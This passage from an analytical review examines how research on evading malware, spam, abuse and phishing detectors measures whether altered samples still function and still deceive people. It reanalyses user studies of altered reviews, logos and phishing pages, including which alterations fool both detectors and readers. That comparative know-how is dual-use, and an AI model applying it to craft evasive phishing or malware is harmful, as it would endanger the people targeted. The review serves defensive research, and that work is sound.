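Unless evasion and functionality are independent, the two rates give only a range for the share of samples that both evade and work. Of the 100 samples, 69 do both if all 11 broken ones are among the 80 that evade, and 80 do if all 11 are among the 20 that the detector catches. The range is narrow because few samples are broken, but it widens when more of them are. Scano and colleagues multiplied AdvDroidZero's evasion rate of 84% against one detector by its average functional rate and estimated that 48% of its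 attempts produced working, evasive malware. With a functional rate of 56%, the true share could be from 40% to 56%.

There are good reasons to expect evasion and breakage to be related. Heavier alterations may make a sample more likely both to evade detection and to break. The link is more direct for a behaviour-based detector, because a program that crashes at once makes few suspicious calls. In both cases, the product overstates the number of usable samples. It could also understate that number, for instance if malware with a simple structure is easier both to disguise and to alter safely.

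Researchers can avoid the assumption by running only the samples that evaded. Ling and colleagues ran a random tenth of them. Against a detector called MalGraph, set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, MalGuise had an evasion rate of 97.5%, and 91.8% of the evading samples they ran kept their behaviour, so about 90% of attempts were usable. The older attack had an evasion rate of 15.6%, and 41.8% of its evading samples kept their behaviour, so about 6.5% of attempts were usable. MalGuise's evasion rate was about six times as high, but its rate of usable samples was nearly fourteen times as high.

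The same file may evade a behaviour-based detector in one run and not in the next, so Digregorio and colleagues counted evasion by run. Under their most permissive limits, the altered malware evaded in 57% or 65% of runs, depending on how the attack prepared for variation. Their functionality test pools five runs, so it doesn't show whether the malware evaded detection and worked in the same run, as an attacker would need.

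### What a sandbox can miss

Execution tests run for a limited time. Digregorio and colleagues stopped each run after 300 seconds, and Scano and colleagues gave each pair of apps four minutes. Malware that waits an hour before acting would look idle in both its original and altered versions, so the two would match even if the alteration had destroyed the harmful part. The same can happen if the malware needs instructions from a server that has since shut down. In their evasion experiments, Digregorio and colleagues excluded samples with fewer than 15 recorded calls, which removes the most inactive programs but not those that do some routine work and then wait.

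Some malware also waits for user interaction before acting. Digregorio and colleagues simulated simple actions such as clicking buttons, and acknowledge that this can't cover every case. Other malware looks for signs of a sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour when it finds them. Testing on physical phones helps with that, but one phone is only one environment. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), a conference talk, presented the first large-scale study of malware that changes its behaviour between machines or over time, using data from 5.6 million computers.

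Longer tests on more machines would give stronger evidence, but no procedure can determine for every program whether a modified version still behaves like the original. Digregorio and colleagues point out that proving two programs equivalent is limited by the halting problem, which shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Matching logs are good evidence that the two versions behave alike under the test conditions, but weaker evidence that they would do so on a victim's computer.

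### The steps that need a person

An execution test starts when the researchers' software launches the program. In a real attack, the malware often has to reach someone first, and that person must download it, open it and perhaps click past a warning. On a phone, they may also have to grant it permissions. Automated tools skip these steps or tap through them.

Skipping these steps matters little when users can't see the alteration, as with unused code or encrypted strings. An evasion test and an execution test together then measure most of what the alteration changes, though they don't measure how many people would run either version.

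Some alterations to malware can change what a person sees. Several generators that Košťál and Jureček used can remove a program's digital signature, after which Windows may warn that the publisher is unknown. Another made files more than ten times larger on average in one part of the collection. Either change could make someone hesitate, but evasion rates and execution tests would not measure that hesitation.

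Researchers disagree about whether altered malware also has to look ordinary to an expert. Pierazzi and colleagues make plausibility a condition of a realistic attack. Scano and colleagues reject it as a strict requirement, because an attacker may only need to get past the detector. They add that nobody had tested whether analysts actually find transplanted code inconspicuous. Their objection is persuasive for apps that go straight from an automatic scanner to people's phones. It is weaker where a company sends uncertain files to human analysts, who might notice large amounts of code that never runs.

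### How people judge malware

Hardly any research tests evasive malware on the people it would infect. The nearest studies ask how people recognise malware in general.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I’m regretting that I hit run*, watched 36 people in an office-like setting decide whether to install real software, some of it malicious, on a Windows laptop. According to the University of Waterloo's *You’re better at spotting malware than you think*, messages from fake coworkers prompted the participants to download the programs. In a second session, participants also had an enhanced task manager that showed which files a program opened and which countries it contacted. TechRadar's *Good news* reports that the participants were basic, intermediate and advanced computer users who judged six programs, half of which contained malware. It says they detected malware with 88% accuracy before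 they had the enhanced task manager.

That accuracy is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. Participants were looking for danger because Lit and colleagues had asked them to assess the threat from the software, and malware was far more common in the study than among the programs most people install. The study also compared malicious software with harmless software, so it did not measure the effect of evasion. That would require giving some participants an altered sample and others the unaltered version.

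In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) studied which features of a suspicious program people and machine-learning models rely on. Class Central's summary of the conference talk describes 110 participants, novices and experts, who classified samples from sandbox reports. Both groups prioritised similar features. These results are relevant to what an analyst might notice after a classifier has missed something, but an ordinary user sees an installer and warning messages, not a report of system activity.

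People may not recognise an infection afterwards either. Sharif, Roundy and colleagues analysed in detail 650 of the 189,272 problem descriptions that customers sent to an antivirus company between 2015 and 2018. Users and experts agreed about most kinds of problem, but for attacks such as malware infections they agreed in only 44% of cases. Malware without visible symptoms could therefore keep running for some time, which is a reason to care whether altered malware still works after its first few minutes.

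A clinical trial with real users is a more direct method. Fernandez and Somayaji (2012) proposed such trials for antivirus products, criticising existing tests for ignoring user behaviour. Their proof-of-concept study aimed to find how people's behaviour and their computers' configuration affect the probability of infection. Such a trial can measure infections under normal use, including the downloads and warnings that sandbox tests skip. But it can only record malware that happens to reach the participants, so it would need a great many of them to provide evidence about evasive samples in particular.

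## Perception ratings: can people see the change in a text, logo or image?

Researchers cannot run a message or a logo to test whether it still works, so they show altered texts and images to people. They usually ask participants to rate how similar two logos are, whether a text reads naturally, or whether it has kept its meaning. These ratings measure noticeability, or whether people perceive a change. Noticeability differs from deception, in which someone accepts a malicious item as genuine, because a person can notice a change without becoming suspicious.

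Take a phishing page with an altered logo. If a share n of visitors notice the alteration, then

deception rate = n × (deception rate among those who notice) + (1 − n) × (deception rate among those who don't)

A rating study estimates only n, the share of people who notice the change. Suppose that 60% notice, and that the page deceives half of those who don't. If everyone who notices leaves the page, the deception rate is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If noticing makes no difference, the rate is 50%.

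### Changes to letters, words and sentences

Attackers can change a text at three levels to get it past a spam or abuse filter, according to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Character-level changes insert, remove or swap letters, or replace them with lookalikes from other alphabets. Word-level changes insert, remove or replace whole words, and sentence-level changes rewrite the sentence. Character-level changes are the smallest, but in one study that Chai and colleagues list, they cut the accuracy of a hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%.

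Chai and colleagues define an adversarial sample as one that people can't tell apart from the original. Letters borrowed from another alphabet may meet that definition, but some of their examples don't. In one, the attacker misspells two words, which any reader would notice. In another, "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". Most people would still read this as a threat, though perhaps a less serious one, but anyone could tell the two sentences apart. The examples do keep roughly the same meaning as the originals, and the defence that Chai and colleagues propose depends on this. It uses a language model to reword a post several times and averages the classifier's results, which helps only if the rewordings keep the meaning.

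A human evaluation of altered text therefore has to measure separately whether the meaning survives, whether the text reads naturally, and whether the reader suspects that someone has altered it. How much each matters depends on what the text is for. A misspelt insult still insults its target, even if the target realises that the writer was dodging a filter. Someone who wants cheap pills may not care that the advertisement reads oddly, but odd wording in a fake bank email could make the reader suspicious.

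Even then, the right comparison is with ordinary phishing, which is often badly written. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, illustrate their filter with an email whose original text already contains "settlment" and "apayment". One more typo might make little difference to readers. It might not help the attacker much either, because the filter corrects misspellings and splits joined words before it classifies the email.

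A moderator could find a useful clue in an alteration that the target of abuse would ignore. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a website where software checks posts for signs of tampering after the classifier has passed them, and sends suspicious ones to a human moderator. Rusert expects people to notice character-level changes more easily than changes to words or sentences. This is reasonable for typos, but a letter from another alphabet can look identical to the one it replaces.

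### How readers judged altered reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 adults all three questions. They had looked at 15 papers that introduced attacks on text classifiers and found that 11 used fewer than ten human judges or none. For their own study, they used nine automatic attacks, published between 2018 and 2021, to change individual words in film and service reviews until a classifier got the sentiment wrong. They left out character-level attacks because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them.

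Each participant read five altered and five original reviews, one at a time in mixed order, with no review appearing in both versions. They judged whether each review was positive or negative, whether it was grammatical, how clear it was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They later saw four more altered reviews, first alone and then beside the originals, and rated how well the changes preserved the meaning.

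Participants gave the correct sentiment for 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate this effect when they conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original, because readers also disagreed with the official label for 11.22% of the unaltered reviews. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals, so the attacks account for a rise of about 39 percentage points in suspicion.

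The attacks also differed from one another, as these four show.

| Reviews | Correct sentiment | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | Not applicable |
| FGA attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Kuleshov attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| BAE attack | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| PSO attack | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |

A single "quality" score would hide the difference between the Kuleshov and BAE attacks. Kuleshov left the sentiment almost intact, but readers suspected nearly two thirds of its output. BAE aroused less suspicion, but readers did little better than guessing at whether its reviews were positive or negative. If the same happened with spam or abuse, many of BAE's messages would no longer convey what the sender intended, while Kuleshov's would still work on readers who tolerate clumsy prose.

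Readers were more likely to suspect altered reviews that they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of those they rated least clear but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest, which is not far above the figure for originals. They were worse at finding the exact changes, picking out 45% of the altered words in the texts they suspected, so a reader can sense that something is wrong with a text without knowing what.

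Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed another finding. They report that readers were more suspicious of altered texts without grammar errors (73.0%) than of those with errors (44.6%), and conclude that grammar is a poor guide to naturalness. But they had asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, readers were actually more suspicious of texts with errors, which is much less surprising. The same mistake would also explain why BERTAttack's reviews had the fewest reported errors of any attack when readers saw them alone, but the most added errors when readers also saw the originals.

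All of these figures come from English reviews of at most 50 words, none of which was spam or abuse, and the readers knew that a computer had altered some of them. The attacks are also old and swap individual words, so they are a poor guide to what a current language model would produce, since it can rewrite a whole message fluently. The result will probably sound more natural, but it may soften a threat or lose the offer that made the message spam, so the main thing to check is whether the meaning is preserved.

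In studies that Chai and colleagues list, rewrites by language models got past a hate-speech classifier in 90.7% of cases and past a misinformation classifier in 15.7%. Either figure could include rewrites that had become harmless, because an evasion rate only measures how often the classifier was evaded.

Kulal and colleagues also test their filter on phishing emails that language models write from scratch. These emails have no original for people to compare them with, so researchers have to ask people directly whether they believe the emails.

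### Altered logos, alone and on a page

A visual phishing detector compares a page's appearance or logo with those of known brands and, if it finds a match, checks whether the domain belongs to that brand. If it fails to recognise the logo, it never checks the domain. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, trained a program to alter logos so that detectors would not recognise them, while limiting how much any pixel could change. They tested it on four logo-recognition models, each set to wrongly match one in a thousand unknown logos. The most effective version got between 42% and 95% of altered logos past them, depending on the model.

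They then asked people to rate pairs of logos from 1 (different) to 5 (similar), within five seconds of seeing each pair. They chose this limit because people rarely look at a website's logo for long. In the smaller of two studies, 30 university students each rated ten pairs, five of which showed an original beside its altered version. For these five pairs, 66% of the ratings were 4 or 5 and 10% were 1 or 2.

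In the control pairs, where the two logos were identical, 95% of ratings were 4 or 5, so the students evidently saw a difference in many of the altered logos. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can't spot significant differences, but a fairer conclusion is that most of the changes were slight.

The larger study adds little because its conclusion contradicts its reported ratings. In it, 287 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk each rated 12 altered pairs. Lee and colleagues write that the average rating was always below the midpoint of 3, which on their scale means that the logos looked different, yet they conclude that most workers found them similar. They may have reversed the scale at some point, but the published account doesn't establish whether workers found the logos similar or different.

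Rating logos in pairs also makes differences easier to spot than they would be in real life, because a phishing victim doesn't see the genuine logo beside the fake. But the participants didn't have to decide whether to trust anything. Yuan and colleagues also object that a logo is only one element of a webpage, and that other automated checks might still catch the page.

In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) placed 2,057 of Lee and colleagues' altered logos on webpages and ran them through PhishIntention, a complete visual phishing detector. Only 113 of the pages (5.49%) got through. Part of the drop from 42% probably comes from the change of target, since Lee and colleagues had trained their program against other models. Even so, the result means that people had rated many logos they would never have seen with this detector in place.

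Hao and colleagues also made their own altered logos, using a method that visibly changes a logo's font or shapes but tries to keep its style. They showed 52 of these logos to 100 people, without mentioning phishing, and asked how much each one resembled the brand. Participants did not see the originals, so they had to rely on memory, as a victim would. The table includes only answers from people who knew the brand.

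| Similarity to the real logo, as scored by PhishIntention | Average human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| 0.60–0.70 | 2.41 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 3.15 |
| 0.80–0.87 | 3.54 |

Logos that the software scored higher also got higher ratings from people, but logos with lower scores evade the detector more often, so the attacker faces a trade-off. The ratings would be more informative if the set had included genuine logos. People remember logos imperfectly, so without that baseline it isn't clear how far a rating of 3.54 falls below what a genuine logo would get.

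### With the original, with other examples, or with nothing

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much the comparison matters. They applied ten published evasion attacks and ten published backdoor attacks to photographs, traffic signs and pictures of digits. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a classifier while it is being built, so that a particular mark in an image later triggers the wrong label. Computer science students at three institutions inspected the images and returned 1,526 questionnaires with about 20 judgements each.

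In one version of the questionnaire, students saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. In another, they saw three harmless images from the same collection and then judged single images as benign or suspicious. A third version left out the examples but was otherwise the same as the second. All three versions included some unaltered images, which gives a false-alarm rate for each.

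| What the students could compare with | Altered images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three other harmless images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Students without reference examples caught more altered images than students who had them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that people unfamiliar with a dataset don't notice attacks. Their case is weakened by false alarms: students without examples also flagged nearly twice as many harmless images, so some of the extra detections came from being more suspicious of every image. Students were worst at telling altered images from harmless ones when they had nothing to compare them with.

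False alarms were also more common among images that already look strange, which makes an alteration easier to hide among them. With no reference, students flagged 48.8% of the harmless images in a collection of digits on busy coloured backgrounds, but under 5.5% of ordinary photographs.

Seeing the original mattered most when an attack changed the look of the whole image. Students noticed a photo filter in 98.6% of side-by-side pairs but flagged only 33–39% of the filtered images when they couldn't see the originals, because a filtered photo on its own looks like any other photo. They noticed a conspicuous square patch about 99% of the time in every condition.

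Liu and colleagues also calculated 24 numerical measures of image similarity and quality, including the distance norms that attackers use to keep changes small. Across all the attacks, 11 of the measures correlated strongly with what students noticed in side-by-side pairs, but none did with their suspicion of single images. The correlations were stronger when the attack spread faint noise over the whole image, so the measures can sometimes replace a user study for that kind of attack, but not for filters or patches.

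The realistic condition depends on who is looking. The owner of a training dataset can check images against the originals. A moderator usually doesn't have the original but has seen thousands of ordinary posts. A phishing victim roughly remembers the real site and normally has no reason to inspect the page. Lee and colleagues collected side-by-side ratings, which are closest to the dataset owner's situation, although their attack targets phishing victims.

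Another reason to be careful with Lee and colleagues' larger study is that Liu and colleagues also tried to run the side-by-side test on Mechanical Turk and gave up because the answers were almost random. Workers flagged about half of the identical pairs and about half of the completely different ones. Lee and colleagues screened their workers and discarded 35 of 322 responses, but Liu and colleagues had quality checks as well.

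### When noticing and believing come apart

Attackers can change phishing pages in many visible ways that, like the photo filter, arouse little suspicion. Companies often redesign their websites, so a visitor may notice a new picture behind a login form without suspecting an attack. Yuan and colleagues found that people tended to overlook a replaced background, although they noticed typos. A visitor may also notice that a logo appears a moment late but blame a slow connection. A high noticeability rating for changes like these would make the attack look weaker than it is.

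An altered item can also look close to the original and still fail to deceive people. Hao and colleagues made phishing pages with altered logos from their highest-rated group, which people had rated as fairly close to the real ones. Participants who knew that the task was to detect phishing recognised 59% of these pages as phishing, while a separate group recognised 45% of the same kind of page with unaltered logos.

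Only 23% of the participants who recognised a page with an altered logo as fake mentioned the logo, while 36% mentioned features such as the colours, layout or typos, which were there before the attack. Since both groups saw pages with those faults, the logos probably explain most of the 14-point difference. But people also recognised 45% of the pages with unaltered logos as fake, so even a flawless imitation of the logo would have failed almost half the time.

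## Experiments that ask people to spot phishing

To test whether altered phishing pages still deceive people, researchers can mix them with genuine pages and ask participants to tell the two apart. The recognition rate is the share of phishing pages that participants identify as phishing. The deception rate is the share they accept as genuine, so a recognition rate of 62% means a deception rate of 38%.

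In the most thorough of these experiments, Yuan and colleagues tested whether pages that evade a detector deceive people as often as ordinary phishing pages do. Earlier work on evasion had not made this comparison.

### Four alterations and two groups

Yuan and colleagues' detector was a random forest that missed only 2% of ordinary phishing pages. They trained it on 80% of a collection of 15,000 legitimate and 15,000 phishing pages. They chose this collection because it stores each page's images and style files along with its code, so they could change the real pages and see how the results would look.

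They then altered each phishing page in one of four ways: adding a row of small images at the bottom, putting typos in the text, making the contents of the password box readable, or placing a picture in the background. They kept only the altered pages that the detector labelled harmless, and also included 28 real phishing pages that had got past a security company's commercial detector.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 470 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The 235 people in the baseline group each saw seven legitimate pages and eight unaltered phishing pages. The other 235 each saw seven legitimate pages, four phishing pages that each had a different one of the four alterations, and four of the real evasive pages. Everyone judged 15 screenshots in random order, one for each of 15 well-known brands such as PayPal, Google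 and DHL.

Participants rated each page from 1 (definitely phishing) to 6 (definitely legitimate), with no neutral option, and wrote down what had influenced them. For the analysis, a rating of 1 to 3 counts as "phishing". (A footnote in the paper has this the wrong way round. It must be a slip, since participants would otherwise have rejected almost nine in ten genuine pages.)

| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
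|---|---|
| Unaltered (baseline group) | 51% |
| All evasive pages (second group) | 62% |
| – with typos | 85% |
| – with footer images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| – real pages that had passed a commercial detector | 63% |

The second group caught more phishing, but not just by calling more pages phishing, since it accepted 88% of the legitimate pages and the baseline group accepted 86%. It did not know more about the subject either, since 137 of its members reported prior knowledge of phishing, compared with 157 in the baseline group.

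The 62% average makes evasive pages look easier to spot than ordinary phishing, but it depends on the mix of pages. Each person in the second group saw one page with typos, three with the other alterations and four real ones. Taking 53% as the middle of the range for the three other alterations gives

(85 + 3 × 53 + 4 × 63) / 8 = 62

The typo page raises this average above the baseline of 51% by (85 − 51)/8, or 4.25 percentage points. The four real pages add another 6 points, and the remaining three pages together add less than 1. If participants had seen only footer images, visible passwords and new backgrounds, the average would have been about 53%, and the main finding would have been that evasive pages are about as hard to spot as any others.

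### The regression in plain words

Someone who is good at spotting phishing will do well on most of the 15 pages, so one person's answers are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each participant a personal level of skill and estimates the effect of the pages on top of it. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the model is

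ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.161 + page type + knows the brand + visits the brand's site + participant

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of being right. Adding a coefficient β on the right multiplies those odds by e^β. Unaltered phishing pages are the reference type, with β = 0. The last column of the table gives approximate recognition rates, calculated from the paper's standard errors and the baseline of 51%.

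| Page type | β | Odds of recognition multiplied by | 95% interval for the recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.723 | 5.6 | 80–89% |
| Real evasive pages | 0.484 | 1.6 | 59–67% |
| Visible password | 0.185 | 1.2 | 49–62% |
| Footer images | 0.049 | 1.05 | 45–59% |
| New background | −0.075 | 0.93 | 42–56% |

Pages with typos and real evasive pages differed significantly from the baseline in how hard they were to recognise (p < 0.001 for both). Chance could easily explain the differences for the other three alterations.

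The typo result is solid, but the result for the real pages is harder to interpret because nobody has the versions that the criminals would have made without trying to evade a detector. Those pages may be easier to recognise because of the evasive changes or because their makers were careless. They also imitate only 8 of the 15 brands, and half of them imitate Google or AT&T, while the unaltered pages cover all 15 brands equally. The 12-point difference shows that these pages were less convincing than the unaltered ones, but it doesn't show that the evasive changes were the reason.

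The regression also has a coefficient of −0.169 for visiting a brand's website sometimes or frequently (p = 0.004). This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.84, which would lower a recognition rate of 51% to about 47%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that people do worse on phishing pages that imitate brands they visit often, and suspect overconfidence is the cause. But the model estimates a single effect for legitimate and phishing pages together, so it can't show that people did worse on the phishing pages specifically. The brands that people visit most may also have had the best imitations in this sample.

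That second possibility points to a gap in the model, which allows for differences between participants but not between pages. Each alteration appeared on just 15 pages, one per brand, and some of those pages were surely more convincing than others. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow for predicting results on new pages.

In a separate analysis of accuracy over all 15 pages, people who already knew about phishing scored 3.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, or about half a page. Age, gender and education made no detectable difference.

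### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Yuan and colleagues describe three of the four alterations as comparable to unaltered phishing in how well they deceive people, because they found no statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it may sound. A non-significant result means that the data would be unsurprising if the alteration had no effect, but they might be just as unsurprising if it had a moderate effect. A very small experiment would find almost no significant differences, even if real ones existed.

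Showing that two kinds of page are practically equal requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check that the whole interval lies inside that margin. All three alterations would fail with a margin of 5 points either side of 51%, because each interval extends beyond it, but all three would pass with a margin of 12 points.

The intervals still indicate the worst case for the attacker. The interval for the visible password has the highest upper end, at which people would recognise 62% of these pages. The pages would then deceive people 38% of the time instead of 49%, a relative drop of less than a quarter. For the new background, the worst case is a fall from 49% to 44%.

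### The reasons people gave

Participants in the second group wrote 3,525 explanations, of which 1,307 mentioned part of the page or a general feeling about it. Two researchers sorted these into themes and agreed well with each other. When participants thought a page was phishing, 38% of the explanations mentioned the text, most often a typo. Layout was mentioned in 23%, images in 9%, and the page's function, such as asking for an unnecessary login, in 23%.

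People who thought a page was legitimate gave vaguer reasons. Nearly half named nothing specific and wrote, for example, that it looked like the PayPal login page. Only 5% mentioned good spelling or grammar.

The next table covers only the pages with one of the four alterations.

| Alteration | Explanations | Called it phishing and named the alteration | Called it phishing for another reason | Called it legitimate |
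|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 93 | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Footer images | 61 | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Visible password | 137 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| New background | 89 | 3% | 48% | 49% |

Except when the alteration was a typo, people rarely mentioned it, even when they judged the page correctly. Participants gave 46 explanations for correctly judging a page with a new background to be phishing, and three of these mentioned the background. The others mentioned flaws the page probably had before it was altered. One participant trusted a page with added footer images partly because it showed a Norton security certificate, so an added image might occasionally even help the phisher.

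For typos, 69 explanations named the alteration and 14 gave another reason. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues' claim that people named the alteration significantly less often than other factors in all four cases.

Explanations like these are weak evidence by themselves. Almost two thirds of the answers had too little detail to categorise, and people often cannot tell what made them suspicious. A strange background might lower someone's trust in a page even if they don't mention it in their answer. But the recognition rates here are consistent with the explanations, since people recognised pages with new backgrounds about as often as pages without them.

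### Why the unaltered baseline is essential

People in these experiments miss about half of ordinary phishing pages, so researchers can learn very little about an alteration from a high deception rate alone. If people miss half of the altered pages, the alteration could be very hard to notice, or it could be obvious to many people and have lowered the miss rate from 80%. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by also testing people on the unaltered pages.

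The baseline also has to consist of comparable pages, as a smaller analysis in the same paper shows. The footer images sat at the bottom of the page, so on long pages participants had to scroll down to see them. Participants recognised 27% of the long pages as phishing and 58% of the short ones. Yuan and colleagues explain this by the images being out of sight on long pages. But hiding an alteration completely should only bring recognition back to the baseline, which was 51% overall, and 27% is far below that. The long pages imitated just two brands, Bank of America and Dropbox, and those imitations may have been more convincing. A separate baseline for the two brands would have shown whether they were.

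The ideal comparison uses the same page with and without the alteration. Yuan and colleagues came close to this by randomly drawing two unaltered pages per brand from the collection they used for the altered ones. But with only 15 pages per alteration, some of the difference between conditions could come from which pages happened to be drawn.

A baseline for people is most useful alongside one for the detector. This detector let through 2% of unaltered phishing pages, and people accepted 49% of such pages, so about 1 in 100 would both evade the detector and deceive a person. People accepted only 15% of the pages with typos, but typos would still help the phisher if more than 6.5% of those pages got past the detector, since 6.5% × 15% is also about 1 in 100. An alteration that most people notice can therefore be useful to the phisher if the detector blocks nearly all unaltered pages. The experiment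 can't show how often each alteration would succeed overall, because participants saw only pages that had already evaded the detector.

### Logos redrawn to keep their meaning

Hao and colleagues used the same experimental design to test whole pages with the kind of altered logo that people had rated for resemblance. Their method, LogoMorph, is based on the idea that people will overlook a large change to a logo if its meaning stays the same. It searches for a different font for lettering while keeping the spelling, colours and spacing. It redraws emblems with an image generator trained to keep a logo's style while making it less like the versions that the detector recognises. One redrawn Bank of America logo keeps the red colour and diamond shape but arranges the stripes differently.

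Each of their 150 participants saw 18 screenshots, one per brand, nine legitimate and nine phishing. For 100 participants, the phishing pages had redrawn logos and had all evaded the full PhishIntention detector. The other 50 saw phishing pages with unaltered logos.

| Group | Phishing pages recognised | Legitimate pages accepted | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn logos | 59% | 79% | 69% |
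| Unaltered phishing | 45% | 75% | 60% |

The participants could tell phishing pages from legitimate ones, although not well. Hao and colleagues call the redrawn logos only slightly more noticeable and compare the 59% to a coin toss. That comparison is misleading because someone tossing a coin would recognise half of the phishing pages but also reject half of the legitimate ones, and the participants rejected only 21% of those.

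The deception rate was also a quarter lower with the redrawn logos, at 41% rather than 55%. The phisher could still deceive many more people by using them if the detector blocks nearly all pages with the original logos. The redrawn logos may not explain the whole drop, because the people who saw them were also four points better at accepting legitimate pages. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but if that group was a little sharper or more careful from the start, the effect of the logos is smaller than the 14-point difference suggests.

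The test for the difference in recognition gave a p-value below 0.001, but it treated every judgement as independent even though each person made nine. A model with a term for each participant, like the one in the webpage study, would have been better. It would widen the uncertainty, but a 14-point difference over 1,350 judgements would probably remain statistically significant.

The 59% result also applies to an attacker who can select logos carefully. Hao and colleagues picked logos that PhishIntention scored as very similar to the originals, just below its threshold for recognising them. An attacker who doesn't know that threshold may need to change the logo more, and people rated more heavily changed logos as less like the brand. When the researchers simulated an attacker who didn't know the detector's inner workings, the share of pages that evaded it ranged from 100% for Instagram to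 2% for PayPal.

In their supplementary analysis, Hao and colleagues report that a technical background made no difference to recognition (59% with one, 60% without) and infer that LogoMorph can fool people whatever their background. Only 14 of the people who saw redrawn logos had a background in computer science or engineering, too few to support that inference. The analysis of phishing knowledge is more informative because 68 people had some knowledge. They recognised phishing no better than the rest (59% against 60%) but accepted more of the legitimate pages (81% against 74%). This may also explain the small advantage of knowledgeable people in the webpage study, since that analysis combined phishing and legitimate pages.

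### Altered copies of genuine pages

Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *From ML to LLM*, tested fakes made with their tool, PhishOracle, which adds features typical of phishing to a brand's genuine page. Some of these features are in the code, and others are visible, such as a faded, blurred or slightly rotated logo, a watermark, or a different font. Phishpedia, the predecessor of PhishIntention, caught 82% of ordinary phishing pages but only 40% of PhishOracle's.

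In one user study, 52 students and IT professionals aged 19 to 26 viewed screenshots drawn from 100 genuine pages and altered versions of them, with the address bar masked. Most participants received a form with 10 genuine and 15 altered pages and labelled each one "phishing" or "legitimate". On average, participants labelled about 48% of the altered pages "legitimate".

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that altering a logo deceives users as well as detectors. The 48% acceptance rate cannot support this without a comparison with unaltered phishing pages. The right baseline in this experiment would have been an exact copy of the genuine page on a criminal's server. With the address hidden, participants could not have told the two apart and should have accepted them equally often. The genuine pages in the study could therefore have served as the baseline. If participants accepted, say, 85%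 of them, the alterations would have lowered acceptance by 37 percentage points. If they accepted only half, the alterations would have made almost no difference, but the participants would have been guessing.

Either way, the blurred logo can help the page get past the detector, but the rest of the page has to deceive people despite the blur.

The detector results have a similar gap, because the ordinary phishing pages came from a public collection while the altered ones were made from genuine pages. That difference could explain some of Phishpedia's drop from 82% to 40%. Kulkarni and colleagues also do not describe excluding pages from the user study that a detector would have caught, so the 48% may include pages that few people would ever see.

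Some newer fakes have no unaltered version. *PhishGen* (2026) examines phishing websites that language models write from scratch. Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of the working ones, largely because it needs a logo to recognise the brand, and the models usually got the brand's name onto the page (84.4%) but not its logo (18.2%). People who rated how closely the sites resembled the real ones often mentioned a missing or broken logo, so the flaw that gets these pages past the detector also makes them look less like the original. It is unclear how much this matters to a victim, because participants rated similarity and did not judge whether a page was phishing. A recognition experiment could test this by comparing the same model's pages with and without a correct logo.

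### The conditions of the test

In the studies of webpage alterations and redrawn logos, the researchers told participants beforehand that the task was to detect phishing, to estimate how well people can do when they are prepared. About half of the pages in these studies were phishing (8 of 15 in one, 9 of 18 in the other), as were 60% in most of the PhishOracle forms. Nobody meets that much phishing in ordinary browsing. The warning and the high share of phishing pages probably both make people more suspicious than they would be while paying a bill.

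Yuan and colleagues call the result an upper bound on users' performance. Priming participants to look for phishing supports that interpretation, but the test as a whole may not give an upper bound, because participants saw screenshots without web addresses. They could not check the domain, click a link or notice that their password manager had failed to fill in the login. Earlier research suggests that most people make poor use of web addresses, so the priming may well have affected performance more than the missing addresses did. But some people do check the address, and a test that hides it will underestimate their performance.

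The comparison between altered and unaltered pages is more reliable than the rates themselves because both groups worked under the same conditions, but it could still mislead. Someone looking for signs of phishing will read the text closely, so the 34-point effect of typos could be smaller among people who skim. The effect of a visible password might be larger outside the experiment. The screenshots showed a ready-made "123456" in the password box, whereas a real victim would see their own password appear in plain text as they typed, which is much harder to overlook.

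The groups also differed in the other pages they saw. Everyone who judged a page with a new background also judged a page with typos and four real evasive pages, while the baseline group saw only unaltered phishing. A page with obvious typos might make people more suspicious for the rest of the session, or it might make the next fake look more convincing by comparison. Showing altered and unaltered pages to the same people, with a different random mix for each person, would reduce this problem.

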